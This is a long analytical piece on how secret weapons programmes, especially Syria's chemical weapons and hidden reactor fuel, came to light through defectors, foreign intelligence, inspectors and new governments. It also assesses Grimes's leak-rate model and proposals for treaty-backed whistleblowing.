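The inspectors soon doubted that Syria had declared everything. From 2014 they raised 26 issues with Syria, and only seven had been resolved by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017. Syria declared neither and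 lost its OPCW voting rights the following year.

Talks between the inspectors and Syrian officials lapsed for more than two and a half years before a new round in autumn 2023, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, in Briefing, Told ‘Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies’ Persist*. Russia maintained at that briefing that Syria had met its obligations. For a decade, the inspectors had a well-founded suspicion that they could not prove, because Assad controlled where they went and whom they met.

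### What inspectors found after Assad

Since Assad fled Syria in December 2024, the OPCW has said that more than 100 locations beyond the 26 that Syria had declared may have been involved in chemical weapons work. It has not published the sources of that list, so it is unclear how much of it came from insiders.

The first year of visits produced modest results. Samples from decaying buried barrels contained a chemical warfare agent, and later samples contained a second one. Syrian officials handed over dozens of boxes of documents, and former weapons experts gave interviews. In May 2026, a team at undeclared sites in the north and centre of the country reported finding dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands more pages of documents.

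Syria's own count was 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, plus materials for making the nerve agent sarin, according to Karabacak (2026). It had also detained 18 people, including senior officers, former scientists and members of the unit that guarded the programme. Military Times reported that the bombs were of the type used in attacks in 2017 and that the rockets matched those fired at Eastern Ghouta in 2013. Assad's government had always denied those attacks.

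Accounts differ about who found the weapons. The OPCW says its inspectors visited sites it considered a high priority. Syria says its experts found the weapons during searches and investigations and that the inspectors then verified them. Both accounts may be right, since the OPCW had a list of suspect places and the new government had soldiers, prisoners and access. Inspectors could probably have confirmed the weapons under Assad too if he had let them into the right buildings.

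In June, Syria corrected the declaration it had inherited, adding a production facility, two storage sites and munitions. In August, an OPCW team verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under OPCW supervision since 2014. The bombs were unfilled, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). They show that Assad had kept the means to deliver chemical agents, but they don't show how much agent he still had. The OPCW's director-general said in a speech that in early November inspectors identified more equipment that they believe served the programme (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

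Russia was not persuaded, and in September its UN ambassador accused the OPCW of politicising the case and dragging it out, according to The National's *Syria breaks with Assad era as it begins destroying chemical weapon materials* (2026). That complaint is harder to sustain now that the bombs have been found, because it would mean that Syria's new rulers and the inspectors had planted the evidence or misread it together.

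### The reactor at Deir ez-Zor

Evidence of a secret Syrian nuclear reactor emerged long before Assad fell. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. In April 2008 American officials said it was a reactor that Syria had been building with North Korean help since about 2001, and published photographs taken inside it during construction. Israeli agents had reportedly copied such photographs from a Syrian official's computer in Vienna. Satellite images had shown the building, but its outer walls hid the reactor's shape.

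Syria denied that the building was a reactor and cleared the ruins. Satellite images showed large-scale work at the site by the end of October 2007, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2010). Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, after the evidence above ground had gone, and Syria then refused them further access. In June 2011 the IAEA's board found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement and, despite the loss of information, concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor (IAEA, 2011).

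Little changed for over a decade, although in 2024 Assad let inspectors take samples at three related locations. The samples contained processed uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). The new government went much further and excavated the bombed site. In August 2026 the inspectors saw cooling equipment consistent with a reactor, according to Zappei's *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (2026).

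On 17 July 2026 Syria also told the IAEA about a site where Assad's government had hidden nuclear material. The agency's director general said inspectors had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach it (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods. The rods are much stronger evidence than a particle on a wipe, because there is little reason to make so many except to fuel a reactor of the kind the IAEA had described. The director general said the design was very efficient at producing material for weapons, but he could not judge what Assad had intended.

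Syria's foreign minister said that his government had notified the IAEA on its own initiative, according to *Syria, IAEA agree on steps to resolve outstanding safeguards issues* (Hadawe, 2026). American and Israeli officials gave a different account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said that Israel had been watching "Site 99", a store of material from the reactor project, and had bombed its entrances shortly after Assad fell. The Israeli officials said that Israel had also threatened to bomb the site again if the material stayed there or if Syria tried to reach it. The United States and Israel eventually agreed to seek Syria's help in removing the material. When Washington raised the matter, Syrian officials said they had not known about it.

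The American and Israeli officials had an interest in taking credit, but the dates support their account. The officials said Syria reached its agreement with the IAEA about three weeks before 10 August, which is within days of the letter of 17 July. Foreign intelligence therefore probably identified the location, and the new government gave inspectors access. The intelligence was imperfect, since an American official said the material included yellowcake, a powder made from uranium ore, whereas most of what the inspectors found was finished fuel.

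On 9 September the IAEA's board ended its finding against Syria without objection (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*). In its statement to the board, Britain asked for further work on where the material had come from (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*). The answer could implicate a foreign supplier.

### How long disclosure took

Each delay in the table runs from the start of the hidden activity or, for weapons left out of a declaration, from the date of the false declaration. Some starting dates are approximate.

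| What was hidden | Start | Public disclosure | Delay | Time since the political change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's nuclear bombs | 1974 | March 1993 | 19 years | 3½ years after de Klerk took office |
| Project Coast | 1981 | 1997–98 | 16–17 years | About 3–4 years after Mandela took office |
| Libya's nuclear programme | Early 1980s, revived 1995 | December 2003 | About 20 years, or 8 from the revival | 9 months after Libya's first approach |
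| Libya's mustard shells | 2004 declaration | Late 2011 | Nearly 8 years | Under 3 months after Gaddafi lost Tripoli |
| Syria's bombs and rockets | 2013 declaration | May 2026 | 12½ years | 17 months after Assad fled |
| Syria's reactor | About 2001 | April 2008 | 7 years | Before any change |
| Fuel for Syria's reactor | Project began about 2001 | August 2026 | Up to 25 years | 20 months after Assad fled |

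Most of the delay in disclosure came before the political change. Once new rulers were in place, disclosure took between a few months and about four years. The Syrian reactor had the shortest total delay, and it was the only case in which foreign intelligence exposed the activity while the old government was still firmly in control and denying it.

Foreign governments often knew something well before these dates. The Soviet Union found South Africa's test site 16 years before de Klerk's speech, and the OPCW was questioning Syria's declaration within a year of receiving it. Political change mostly contributed to the later stages of disclosure, above all by providing proof. The Libyan shells are the exception, because no suspicions about them were public before the new authorities reported them.

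### Why new rulers open the files

A new government can admit to a violation without accepting blame for it. Yeltsin could do this when he admitted the Soviet biological programme existed, and so could Syria's new rulers. Evidence of chemical attacks also helps Syria's rulers prosecute officials of the old regime and explain why they overthrew it. This was harder for De Klerk because his own party had built the bombs, but he could present their destruction as an achievement.

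Disclosure also brings rewards. Syria recovered its rights in the OPCW on 9 July 2026, a few weeks after it corrected its declaration, and the IAEA's board cleared it eight days after receiving the agency's report on the hidden fuel. Libya got sanctions lifted. New rulers may also fear the weapons, because loyalists of the old regime could sell or use them, or a neighbour could bomb the storage sites.

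Some of these reasons disappear if the new rulers want the weapons for themselves or need the support of the people who made them. Russia's military scientists kept their jobs and their closed laboratories after Yeltsin's admission. In Syria, the army and security services that had guarded the chemical programme collapsed with the regime, leaving no similarly powerful group to object.

### What disappears before anyone looks

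Even a willing government may not be able to reveal much, because officials who expect to lose power have time to burn papers. Syria's foreign minister said Assad's government had hidden or destroyed records of the chemical programme. Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* reports that he also mentioned landmines and damaged sites. Syria has handed over 100,000 documents, but inspectors cannot tell from the number what is missing.

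War can also destroy evidence. In the days after Assad fled, Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites to keep their contents from falling into the wrong hands. The OPCW warned that such strikes could spread contamination and ruin evidence. Thieves and soldiers can also reach a site before inspectors do. Syria reported 75 undeclared cylinders at a location near Aleppo, but they vanished. The army opened an investigation, and the OPCW was still waiting for the findings in May 2026.

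The people who knew most may leave or keep quiet. Randa Slim of the Stimson Center, an American research institute, told Military Times that former officials might still have access to chemical materials and could sell them to militant groups. Compartmentation makes it even harder for a new government to learn what it has inherited. If Syria's new officials did not know about the uranium behind the walls of a state building, they needed foreigners to tell them it was there.

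An incomplete archive makes it harder to prove that nothing remains. The Iraq Survey Group needed more than a year of searching and questioning under military occupation to conclude that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles. The OPCW has far fewer people in Syria than the group had in Iraq, and more than 100 suspected sites to check.

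## Who came first: comparing the cases

Most of the programmes described so far took more than one source to expose, so the table names the leading source at each of the four stages of disclosure.

"External" includes foreign intelligence with no known insider behind it, and "new rulers" means a change of government. "Mixed" means several sources contributed or accounts conflict. The years run from the start of the hidden work, or from a false declaration, until the public learned the main facts. Several starting dates and most head counts are approximate, and a dash marks a programme without a firm head count.

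| Programme | Years hidden | People | Suspicion | Identification | Location | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 21 | 65,000 | External | Insider | Mixed | New rulers |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | About 9 | Thousands | External | Insider | External | External |
| Iraq's biological weapons | About 10 | 500 | External | External | External | Mixed |
| Israel's nuclear weapons | 29 | Thousands | External | External | External | Insider |
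| Taiwan's plutonium work | 21 | – | External | Mixed | Insider | Insider |
| North Korea's undeclared plutonium | 3 | – | External | External | External | External |
| Iran: Natanz and centrifuge tests | About 3 | – | External | External | Mixed | External |
| Iran: Fordow | At least 3 | – | External | Insider | External | External |
| Iran: old weapons sites | Over 20 | – | External | Insider | Insider | External |
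| South Africa's nuclear bombs | 19 | Hundreds | External | External | External | New rulers |
| South Africa's Project Coast | 16–17 | – | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | New rulers |
| Libya's nuclear programme | 8 from its revival | – | Unclear | Insider | Same ruler | Same ruler |
| Libya's mustard shells | Nearly 8 | – | New rulers | New rulers | New rulers | New rulers |
| Syria's undeclared chemical weapons | 12½ | – | External | External | Mixed | New rulers |
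| Syria's reactor | 7 | – | External | Insider | External | New rulers |

### What the count shows

External sources raised the first suspicion in 12 of the 15 cases, and insiders in none. Insiders did much better at identification, leading in six cases, as many as external sources. They were most useful when outsiders could already see something but did not understand it, such as the saucer-shaped magnets in Iraq or the tunnels at Fordow. External sources led at location, by seven cases to two. New rulers supplied the proof in six cases, external sources in five and insiders in two.

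These totals depend on how the cases are classified. They count stolen documents as insider evidence, although foreign agents took both the Iranian archive and the photographs of Syria's reactor. Counting those two cases as external would leave insiders with four identifications and external sources with eight. Two of those four, Fordow and Libya's nuclear programme, rest on unconfirmed accounts of what Alireza Akbari and Urs Tinner told foreign intelligence. That leaves only Vladimir Pasechnik and the Iraqi engineer as well-attested insiders who identified a programme.

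The results also depend on how the table divides and classifies cases. Iran accounts for three of the five cases in which external sources supplied the proof, so a table with one row per country would reduce the five to three. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme without losing power, so his decision does not count as a change of government, but a broader category of political change might include it. A table of who first told the public would credit an Iranian exile group with revealing the location of Natanz.

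The result for proof is fairly robust, because new rulers come first or nearly first under any of these rules. They can open buildings and order officials to talk. The result for suspicion, 12 to nil, is weaker than it looks because it depends on what intelligence agencies have chosen to reveal.

### What the table cannot count

The table includes only programmes that somebody eventually exposed. It omits any that neither insiders nor inspectors revealed, so it makes both groups look more effective than they are, by an unknown amount.

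Deterrence creates a different bias. Suppose ten governments consider building a secret weapons plant and fear of inspectors stops eight of them. The other two build where inspectors have no access, and defectors later expose both. Historians would credit defectors with every discovery, even though inspection had prevented eight programmes.

Inspectors also had no right to look for several of these programmes, including the Soviet, Israeli and South African ones, so these cases don't show how well inspection works. Iraq after 1991 is a fairer test because inspectors could go anywhere, and they did well there on biological agents.

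The table probably undercounts insiders, because intelligence services and other organisations keep their sources secret. According to *The Disclosure Dilemma*, an article about nuclear intelligence, organisations such as the IAEA have to protect sensitive information about proliferation as well as make states more transparent. Some suspicions listed as external may therefore have begun with an insider.

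The table also leaves out cases where there was nothing to find. The most important is Iraq in 2002, where the inspectors were much closer to the truth than Curveball and the other exiles. Inspectors can also give positive evidence that a state is hiding nothing. In South Africa, the IAEA recalculated the enrichment plant's output day by day. According to the National Academies, the result matched the declared stock of highly enriched uranium to within 25 kilograms, or about 5 per cent. That margin is still roughly enough for one bomb by the IAEA's standard, but an insider could hardly have vouched for the whole stock so precisely.

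### Studies of how well governments detect programmes

Researchers who have assessed the accuracy of American intelligence on nuclear programmes disagree about its typical mistake. Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist who has worked on the question with Adam Mount, examined American analyses of 16 countries, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. Koch reports in *Weapons grade* that the United States had overestimated nuclear capabilities in nine of them. An earlier conference paper, *Misunderestimation* (2006), described a mixed record of overestimates and underestimates.

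Montgomery thinks that existing policy often distorts analysts' conclusions. In one of his examples, American warnings about a North Korean uranium enrichment programme became more ominous as relations worsened in the early 2000s. He presented this work in the summer of 2010, when the warnings looked dubious. That November, North Korea showed American visitors a new centrifuge plant. Analysts may have exaggerated the programme's progress in 2002, but the episode shows how much a verdict on an old estimate can depend on when someone makes it.

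Alex Bollfrass reached almost the opposite conclusion after comparing American, British and German intelligence during the Cold War. He writes in Good Authority that British and American estimates were correct well over 90 per cent of the time, and that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. Continental European services were wrong half the time. He and Montgomery may disagree partly because Montgomery's summary counts countries, and an agency can misjudge a country once after dozens of correct reports about it.

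Even a good estimate may be of little use as a warning. In 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee promised ministers six months' notice if India prepared a nuclear test in the atmosphere, and longer for a full-scale underground test. It added that India could prepare a mere demonstration at short notice and probably conceal it. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a study of how three countries' intelligence services assessed India and Argentina, records that the committee judged India "very well placed to make a simple device" in December 1973. The committee gave no specific warning before India exploded one in May 1974.

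These studies score estimates as right or wrong, so they don't show whether a spy or a satellite supplied the information. But Bollfrass found that intelligence tended to be more accurate where IAEA inspection was stricter, even when the inspectors were only checking open facilities. He suggests that their presence makes secret work harder to conceal. States willing to accept strict inspection may also be easier to judge because they have less to hide.

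Civilian nuclear power seems to make a weapons programme easier to detect but harder to assess accurately. Miller, a political scientist, finds that a nuclear energy programme makes others more likely to detect a weapons effort running alongside it. In Bollfrass's data, analysts were more often wrong about large and complex programmes, including those that produced nuclear energy.

Vipin Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) compares how states fare when they hide their nuclear work, race openly, keep their options open or rely on a powerful protector. Narang counts South Africa as the only hider that built a bomb. He treats Israel as a sheltered state rather than a hider, which fits Washington's decision to tolerate what it knew. His result suggests that it is very hard to hide a nuclear programme until it succeeds. It does not show that detection caused every failure, since Libya, for example,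 had left most of its centrifuge parts in their boxes.

The table broadly supports the National Academies committee's view that human sources are best for finding hidden stores and technical means are best for finding secret production. External sources located most of the plants and reactors, while Libya's mustard shells became known only when new authorities reported them. Syria's hidden uranium is a possible exception, because foreign intelligence apparently found it first, by means that remain secret.

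### A secret kept from the public but not from Moscow

The Soviet government knew the general outlines of the Manhattan Project, and many sensitive technical details, before the American public learned what the project was for in August 1945, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and George Koval all worked on the project and passed information to Soviet intelligence. Despite these leaks, people often cite the project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as proof that a government can keep a huge secret.

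Whether the project leaked therefore depends on who was not supposed to know. A spy's employers want him to keep his access, so they have reason not to publish what he tells them. The leak can then remain secret from both the public and the government whose secrets were leaked. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* recounts that after the war, American intelligence agencies thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, expected it to take 20 years, and President Harry Truman thought it would never happen. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

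Chang Hsien-yi and Dieter Gerhardt also gave their information, on Taiwan and South Africa respectively, to a foreign power rather than the public. Such a leak can be enough for a government that can act alone, as Washington did with Taiwan. It is less useful to the other members of a treaty, who may never hear of it or may have to take the accuser's word.

### A formula for leaks

The number of people who know a secret ought to affect how long it lasts. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, David Grimes (2016) turned this idea into a formula to test whether conspiracies such as a faked moon landing could have stayed secret if they had been real.

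Suppose that *N* people know a secret and that each has the same small chance *p* of revealing it in any one year. This chance is the leak rate. One person keeps quiet for a year with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes takes the chance that at least one person talks, φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, as the average number of leaks per year. If leaks occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one within *t* years is:

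L = 1 − e^(−φt)

When *pN* is small, φ is almost equal to *pN*, and the formula becomes L ≈ 1 − e^(−pNt).

Grimes estimated *p* from three American scandals that insiders exposed. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of having leaked by the time it did, and calculated the lowest leak rate consistent with that assumption.

| Scandal | People | Years | Leak rate per million people per year |
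|---|---|---|---|
| Internet surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He then used the lowest rate, to be as generous as possible to people who believe in conspiracies. Two hypothetical programmes show that this choice makes a large difference.

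| Programme | Chance of a leak at 4.09 per million | Chance of a leak at 245 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people for 10 years | 33% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 people for 3 years | 0.4% | 19% |

At the lower rate, a group that wants to keep the risk under 5 per cent for ten years can have at most 1,257 members.

The short formula agrees well with the full one for groups of this size. For 10,000 people over ten years, it gives 33.6 per cent instead of 33.0. But for a million people over one year, the short formula gives 98 per cent and the full one only 63. They differ because φ is a probability and cannot exceed 1, which limits the full formula to one expected leak a year, however many people know. The short formula follows more directly from the assumption that people leak independently, and it is the better choice for very large groups.

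Grimes also made an error about groups that shrink as members die. His curves showed the chance that the secret had already leaked falling over time, which is impossible. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the product φ*t* with a sum of the changing yearly risks. The correction did not change the results for groups of constant size, including those above.

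### How far to trust the leak rate

The value of *p*, the leak rate, is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. It comes from only three cases, and the highest estimate is 60 times the lowest. All three are also secrets that came out, and leaving out secrets that people kept makes the estimated rate too high. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares this to judging toupees only by the ones you notice, which are the bad ones.

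Grimes's head counts bias the estimate in the other direction. He counted the NSA's entire staff, although far fewer employees would have known about the surveillance programme. For Tuskegee, he used the recent number of officers in the whole US Public Health Service. If fewer people knew, each must have been more likely to talk. It is impossible to say which error is larger.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, adds that the three cases have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals, so their study was hardly secret in the way a weapons plant is. Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed these scandals had not taken part in them. He replies on Grimes's behalf that they did at least work for the institutions concerned. People who learn of their colleagues' wrongdoing can expose it just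 as participants can, but counting them makes it even harder to say how many people *N* should include.

The model also assumes that one leak is enough to expose the secret. Hagen objects that people often disregard confessions. American officials did not act on what several Israelis told the US embassy about Dimona in 1967, and an army scientist dismissed Ken Alibek's account of engineered germs as fantasy. Grimes's formula gives the chance that someone talks, which is higher than the chance that someone talks and convinces anyone important.

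Finally, the leak rate is unlikely to stay constant, because insiders respond to events. In 1992, soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, Alibek left for the United States and Vil Mirzayanov went to the newspapers. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, instead describes the leak process as "memoryless", meaning that the risk of a leak in a given year does not depend on what happened before.

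Two of the programmes suggest how much the leak rate can vary. With 65,000 people and Grimes's lowest rate, the Soviet biological weapons programme would have had an even chance of a leak within three years. Its first high-level defector appeared 16 years after Biopreparat was founded. From that interval, Grimes's method gives a rate of about 0.7 leaks per million people per year, one sixth of his lowest rate, which he considered extremely generous. The true figure is probably higher, because the programme started smaller and junior staff may have talked without anyone noticing. Even so, his lowest rate is not a safe minimum for a police state with strict compartmentation.

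The Manhattan Project suggests the opposite. At least four people passed its secrets to Moscow in about three years. Even if all 130,000 workers had known the secret throughout, the rate would be about ten leaks per million people per year, which is two and a half times Grimes's rate. Most workers knew very little, so the rate among those who knew secrets must have been much higher.

The model is therefore more useful for comparing programmes than for predicting when a particular one will leak. Other things being equal, a programme with ten times as many people has about ten times the risk of a leak, as long as the risk is small. Ross points out in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments of this kind cannot rule out a small conspiracy that never needs to recruit anyone else.

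### Combining the chances of detection

A hidden plant faces several risks of detection at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that over ten years an insider has a 33 per cent chance of revealing it, satellites a 30 per cent chance and inspectors a 40 per cent chance. If these chances were independent, the plant would have a 28 per cent chance of escaping all three (0.67 × 0.70 × 0.60) and a 72 per cent chance of being detected, although no single method is likely to succeed.

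In practice, the chances are linked, partly because a state that is good at hiding from one method is often good at hiding from others. Suppose half of all violators are careless and half are careful, and each of the three methods has a 50 per cent chance of catching a careless violator but only a 10 per cent chance of catching a careful one. Each method then catches 30 per cent of violators on average. Treating the methods as independent gives a combined chance of 66 per cent, but the true average is 57 per cent. The combined chance of catching a careful state, which is probably the more dangerous kind, is only 27 per cent.

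Different methods can also make each other more effective. Suppose inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of finding a plant unaided and an 80 per cent chance if an insider gives them the address, and the chance of such a tip is 30 per cent. They will find the plant 38 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), almost twice as often as without insiders. If the state admits no inspectors, an insider may still talk, but nobody can visit the site to check.

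Inspectors help insiders in turn, because their presence makes a defection more damaging to the state. Hussein Kamel's flight from Iraq in 1995 was dangerous to Baghdad largely because inspectors could follow up whatever he told them. If Iraq had already expelled them, it could have denounced him as a traitor and waited.

Hiding a programme from inspectors probably also makes leaks more likely, because it requires people to help. Biopreparat's staff had to memorise cover stories and clear out laboratories before the Western visits, and Iraqi officials had to produce false delivery records. Everyone who helps with a deception learns that there is something to hide, so even an inspection that finds nothing may increase the number of people who could later expose the programme.

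It is therefore misleading to ask whether a treaty should rely on insiders or inspectors. If negotiators gave up inspection rights because defectors have exposed so much, the next defector's information would be less useful.

### After detection

In a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, *After Detection—What?*, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that arms control experts were too preoccupied with how to detect violations. A government deciding whether to cheat also considers what other states will do if they catch it, and they may do very little. The evidence may be ambiguous, and a democratic government may find it hard to persuade voters to pay for a response.

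A simple calculation illustrates his point. If the chance of detection is 90 per cent but other states respond to only one detected violation in ten, a cheat faces a 9 per cent risk of punishment. If the chance of detection is 40 per cent but they respond four times out of five, the risk is 32 per cent. Better satellites would do little to raise the risk in the first case.

*Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking* (Sokolski, 2018) reports on a two-year project in which more than 50 officials, intelligence officers and academics discussed eight nuclear cases. The aim was to establish when intelligence had led governments to act against proliferation, and why in other cases it had not.

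The quality of the evidence does not explain why the cases in the table had such different consequences. The United States tolerated Israel's weapons but made Taiwan, which depended on its protection, give up its programme. The physical evidence against North Korea's 1992 declaration was the clearest of all, yet the Security Council responded mildly.

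## Why insiders speak or stay silent, and how treaties might help them

Each leak begins with a person who decides to talk, usually at some risk, although Grimes's formula treats leaks as random events. Treaties can change what that person stands to gain or lose. Since the 1940s, scientists and lawyers have proposed agreements that would make it legal, or even compulsory, to report one's own government for hiding weapons.

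### Weighing the gains and the costs

Insiders have spoken for different reasons. Vanunu thought Israel's nuclear weapons were immoral, while Chang feared what ambitious politicians in Taiwan might do with a bomb. Curveball, who only claimed to be an insider, wanted asylum, according to the CIA. Others have a grievance, need money, or hope for a post under the next government. They have to weigh these motives against the risk of prison, exile, reprisals against their families and not being believed. Iran hanged Alireza Akbari as a British spy, and Saddam's security services killed Hussein Kamel.

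A simple inequality puts these considerations together. An insider has reason to speak if:

bV + G > E + rC

*V* is how much the insider values stopping the programme, and *b* is the chance that outsiders believe him and act. *G* is his personal gain, such as money or asylum. *E* is what he is certain to lose, such as his career. *C* is the harm he suffers if his government punishes him or his family, and *r* is the chance that it does.

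Suppose, with invented numbers, that *V* is 100, *b* is 30 per cent, *G* is 10, *E* is 20, *C* is 80 and *r* is 50 per cent. The balance is 30 + 10 − 20 − 40, or −20, so he stays silent. The table shows what happens if a treaty changes one thing at a time. It also shows the effect on an impostor who already lives safely abroad.

| Change | Insider's balance | Effect on the impostor |
|---|---|---|
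| None | −20 | – |
| The chance that outsiders act rises to 60% because they check reports better | +10 | Deters him |
| The chance of punishment falls to 20% | +4 | None, because he was never in danger |
| A reward worth 25 for a plausible story | +5 | Attracts him |

Each change alone is enough to make this insider speak, but only better checking also discourages liars. Few people weigh their motives this way, and many never think of speaking at all.

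### What keeps people silent

In *Arms Control Procedure*, Portnoy (1971) lists four things that a system of popular reporting needs: people willing to report violations, a safe way for them to do it, a good chance that they will recognise a violation, and an authority that can tell whether their reports are true.

Compartmentation makes it hard for workers to recognise violations. Even a fairly simple rocket, the German V-2, had more than 80,000 parts, so a state would need thousands of workers to build one. But a man who machines valves may not know whether they are for a permitted rocket or a banned one. Portnoy thought that in a closed society such as the Soviet Union, particularly few workers might understand what they were contributing to.

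Those who do understand may approve of the work. Soviet biologists who believed they were defending the country against an American programme had a patriotic reason to keep quiet. A government that signs a treaty and then breaks it also gives its citizens two contradictory policies. Portnoy expected most people to do nothing, especially if events since the signing seemed to justify the violation.

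Loyalty discourages even insiders who disapprove of a programme from reporting it. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, later helped to found the Pugwash movement of scientists against nuclear weapons. In *Societal Verification* (1993), he writes that children do not tell on their brothers and sisters, and that schools and trade unions shun those who inform. Nations enforce the same rule with criminal law.

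Governments can also punish people without using the courts. In the Soviet Union, the Communist Party was involved in most of daily life, and its disciplinary procedures were above state law. No treaty could have protected a Soviet engineer from losing his flat or his friends.

One researcher whom Portnoy quotes was more hopeful, arguing that idealistic scientists would be likely to expose any large secret project. To keep it secret, he argued, a state would have to frighten them or recruit only fanatical patriots, who are rarely creative. The Soviet biological weapons programme counts against this, since it employed many capable scientists and Biopreparat went sixteen years without a high-level defection.

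### What people say they would do

In 1958 the American Institute of Public Opinion and its partners abroad asked people in the United States, Britain, West Germany, France, Japan and India about reporting secret weapons work. According to Rotblat, clear majorities in all six countries wanted to make reporting a citizen's duty, and at least half in each said they would report such work themselves. Among scientists and engineers the figure was 84 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for everyone else. Scientists and engineers made up only about 1.5 per cent of the people polled, but Rotblat calls the difference significant and concludes that they are the key group. A Norwegian survey in 1964 also found overwhelming support.

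The poll probably exaggerates how many people would report their own government. It asked what they would do if they knew that "someone" in their country was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons. Portnoy points out that it is unclear how many respondents thought "someone" might mean the government. People who would report a criminal gang might not report their defence ministry.

All six countries were democracies, and people risked nothing by saying yes to an interviewer. Before the 2003 war, Iraqi scientists had to decide in practice whether to talk, and most of those whom UN inspectors asked for private interviews did not accept the inspectors' terms.

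### Paying for information

The United States has a large reward scheme for people who report financial wrongdoing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. When Congress created the scheme, a Senate committee explained that whistleblowers often risk "career suicide" (Wang, 2026, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*).

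The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) shows how much sorting this requires. The commission received about 27,000 tips that year, including some 12,000 from two people who had sent more than 14,000 the year before. It awarded over $60 million to 48 people and refused awards to 275, so about one claimant in seven received an award. It also barred five people from the scheme for repeatedly making frivolous claims.

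The SEC's rules are meant to favour useful informants over opportunists. The information must be original, the informant must come forward before investigators ask, and the SEC pays only if the case succeeds and it collects the money. People who took part in the wrongdoing can still claim, but they may get less. In 2025 the SEC cut four awards because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it, and eight because of unreasonable delay. A weapons treaty would also need to let participants claim rewards, because the people who know most about a secret programme usually helped to build it.

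Rewards are also unpredictable. The total fell from $600 million in the 2023 fiscal year to $60 million in 2025, according to Wang. By August 2026 it had risen to $88 million for that year, but three people had received almost 90 per cent of it. The SEC refused all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of that year, as Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports. Stephen Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center, a campaign group, says large awards are the key to attracting senior executives. The published totals don't show who would have come forward without a reward, so they can't confirm this.

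The scheme would be hard to copy for weapons. The SEC pays whistleblowers from the penalties it collects, and it belongs to a state that can force companies to hand over documents. When a government hides a weapons plant, the wrongdoer also controls the police and the courts, and there is usually no fine to share. In 1961 the physicist Leo Szilard suggested a way round this, in which the accused government would pay the informant $1 million, tax-free, and get it back if the information proved false. But a government that is hiding weapons would be unlikely to pay, because paying would amount to a confession, and it might arrest the informant instead.

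### Inspection by the people

Szilard suggested in a 1946 essay that citizens could help to monitor arms control. In the late 1950s Lewis Bohn and Seymour Melman, working separately, developed the idea into what became known as "inspection by the people", in which people would report violations by their own governments to an international authority. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn included it in a proposed revision of the UN Charter. Their draft required anyone with information about a violation to report it immediately to a UN inspection service, and barred any nation from punishing them for doing so. The General Assembly would make rules on rewards for informants and asylum for them and their families.

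Bohn wanted national laws that made it a crime to hide a violation from the inspectors. He also wanted each government to publicise these laws, and he would have treated failure to publicise them as a major violation in itself.

In September 1960 a scientist asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether he would agree to turn the whole population into an inspection force. Khrushchev replied that he was ready to sign such a proposal "at any time". The promise was easy to make in a question-and-answer session, but nobody held him to it, and his successors founded Biopreparat in 1973.

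Interest then faded. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a workshop at Princeton University, attributes this partly to American fears of spying. Governments also developed surveillance aircraft and satellites, which let them watch each other's large weapons sites without help from insiders.

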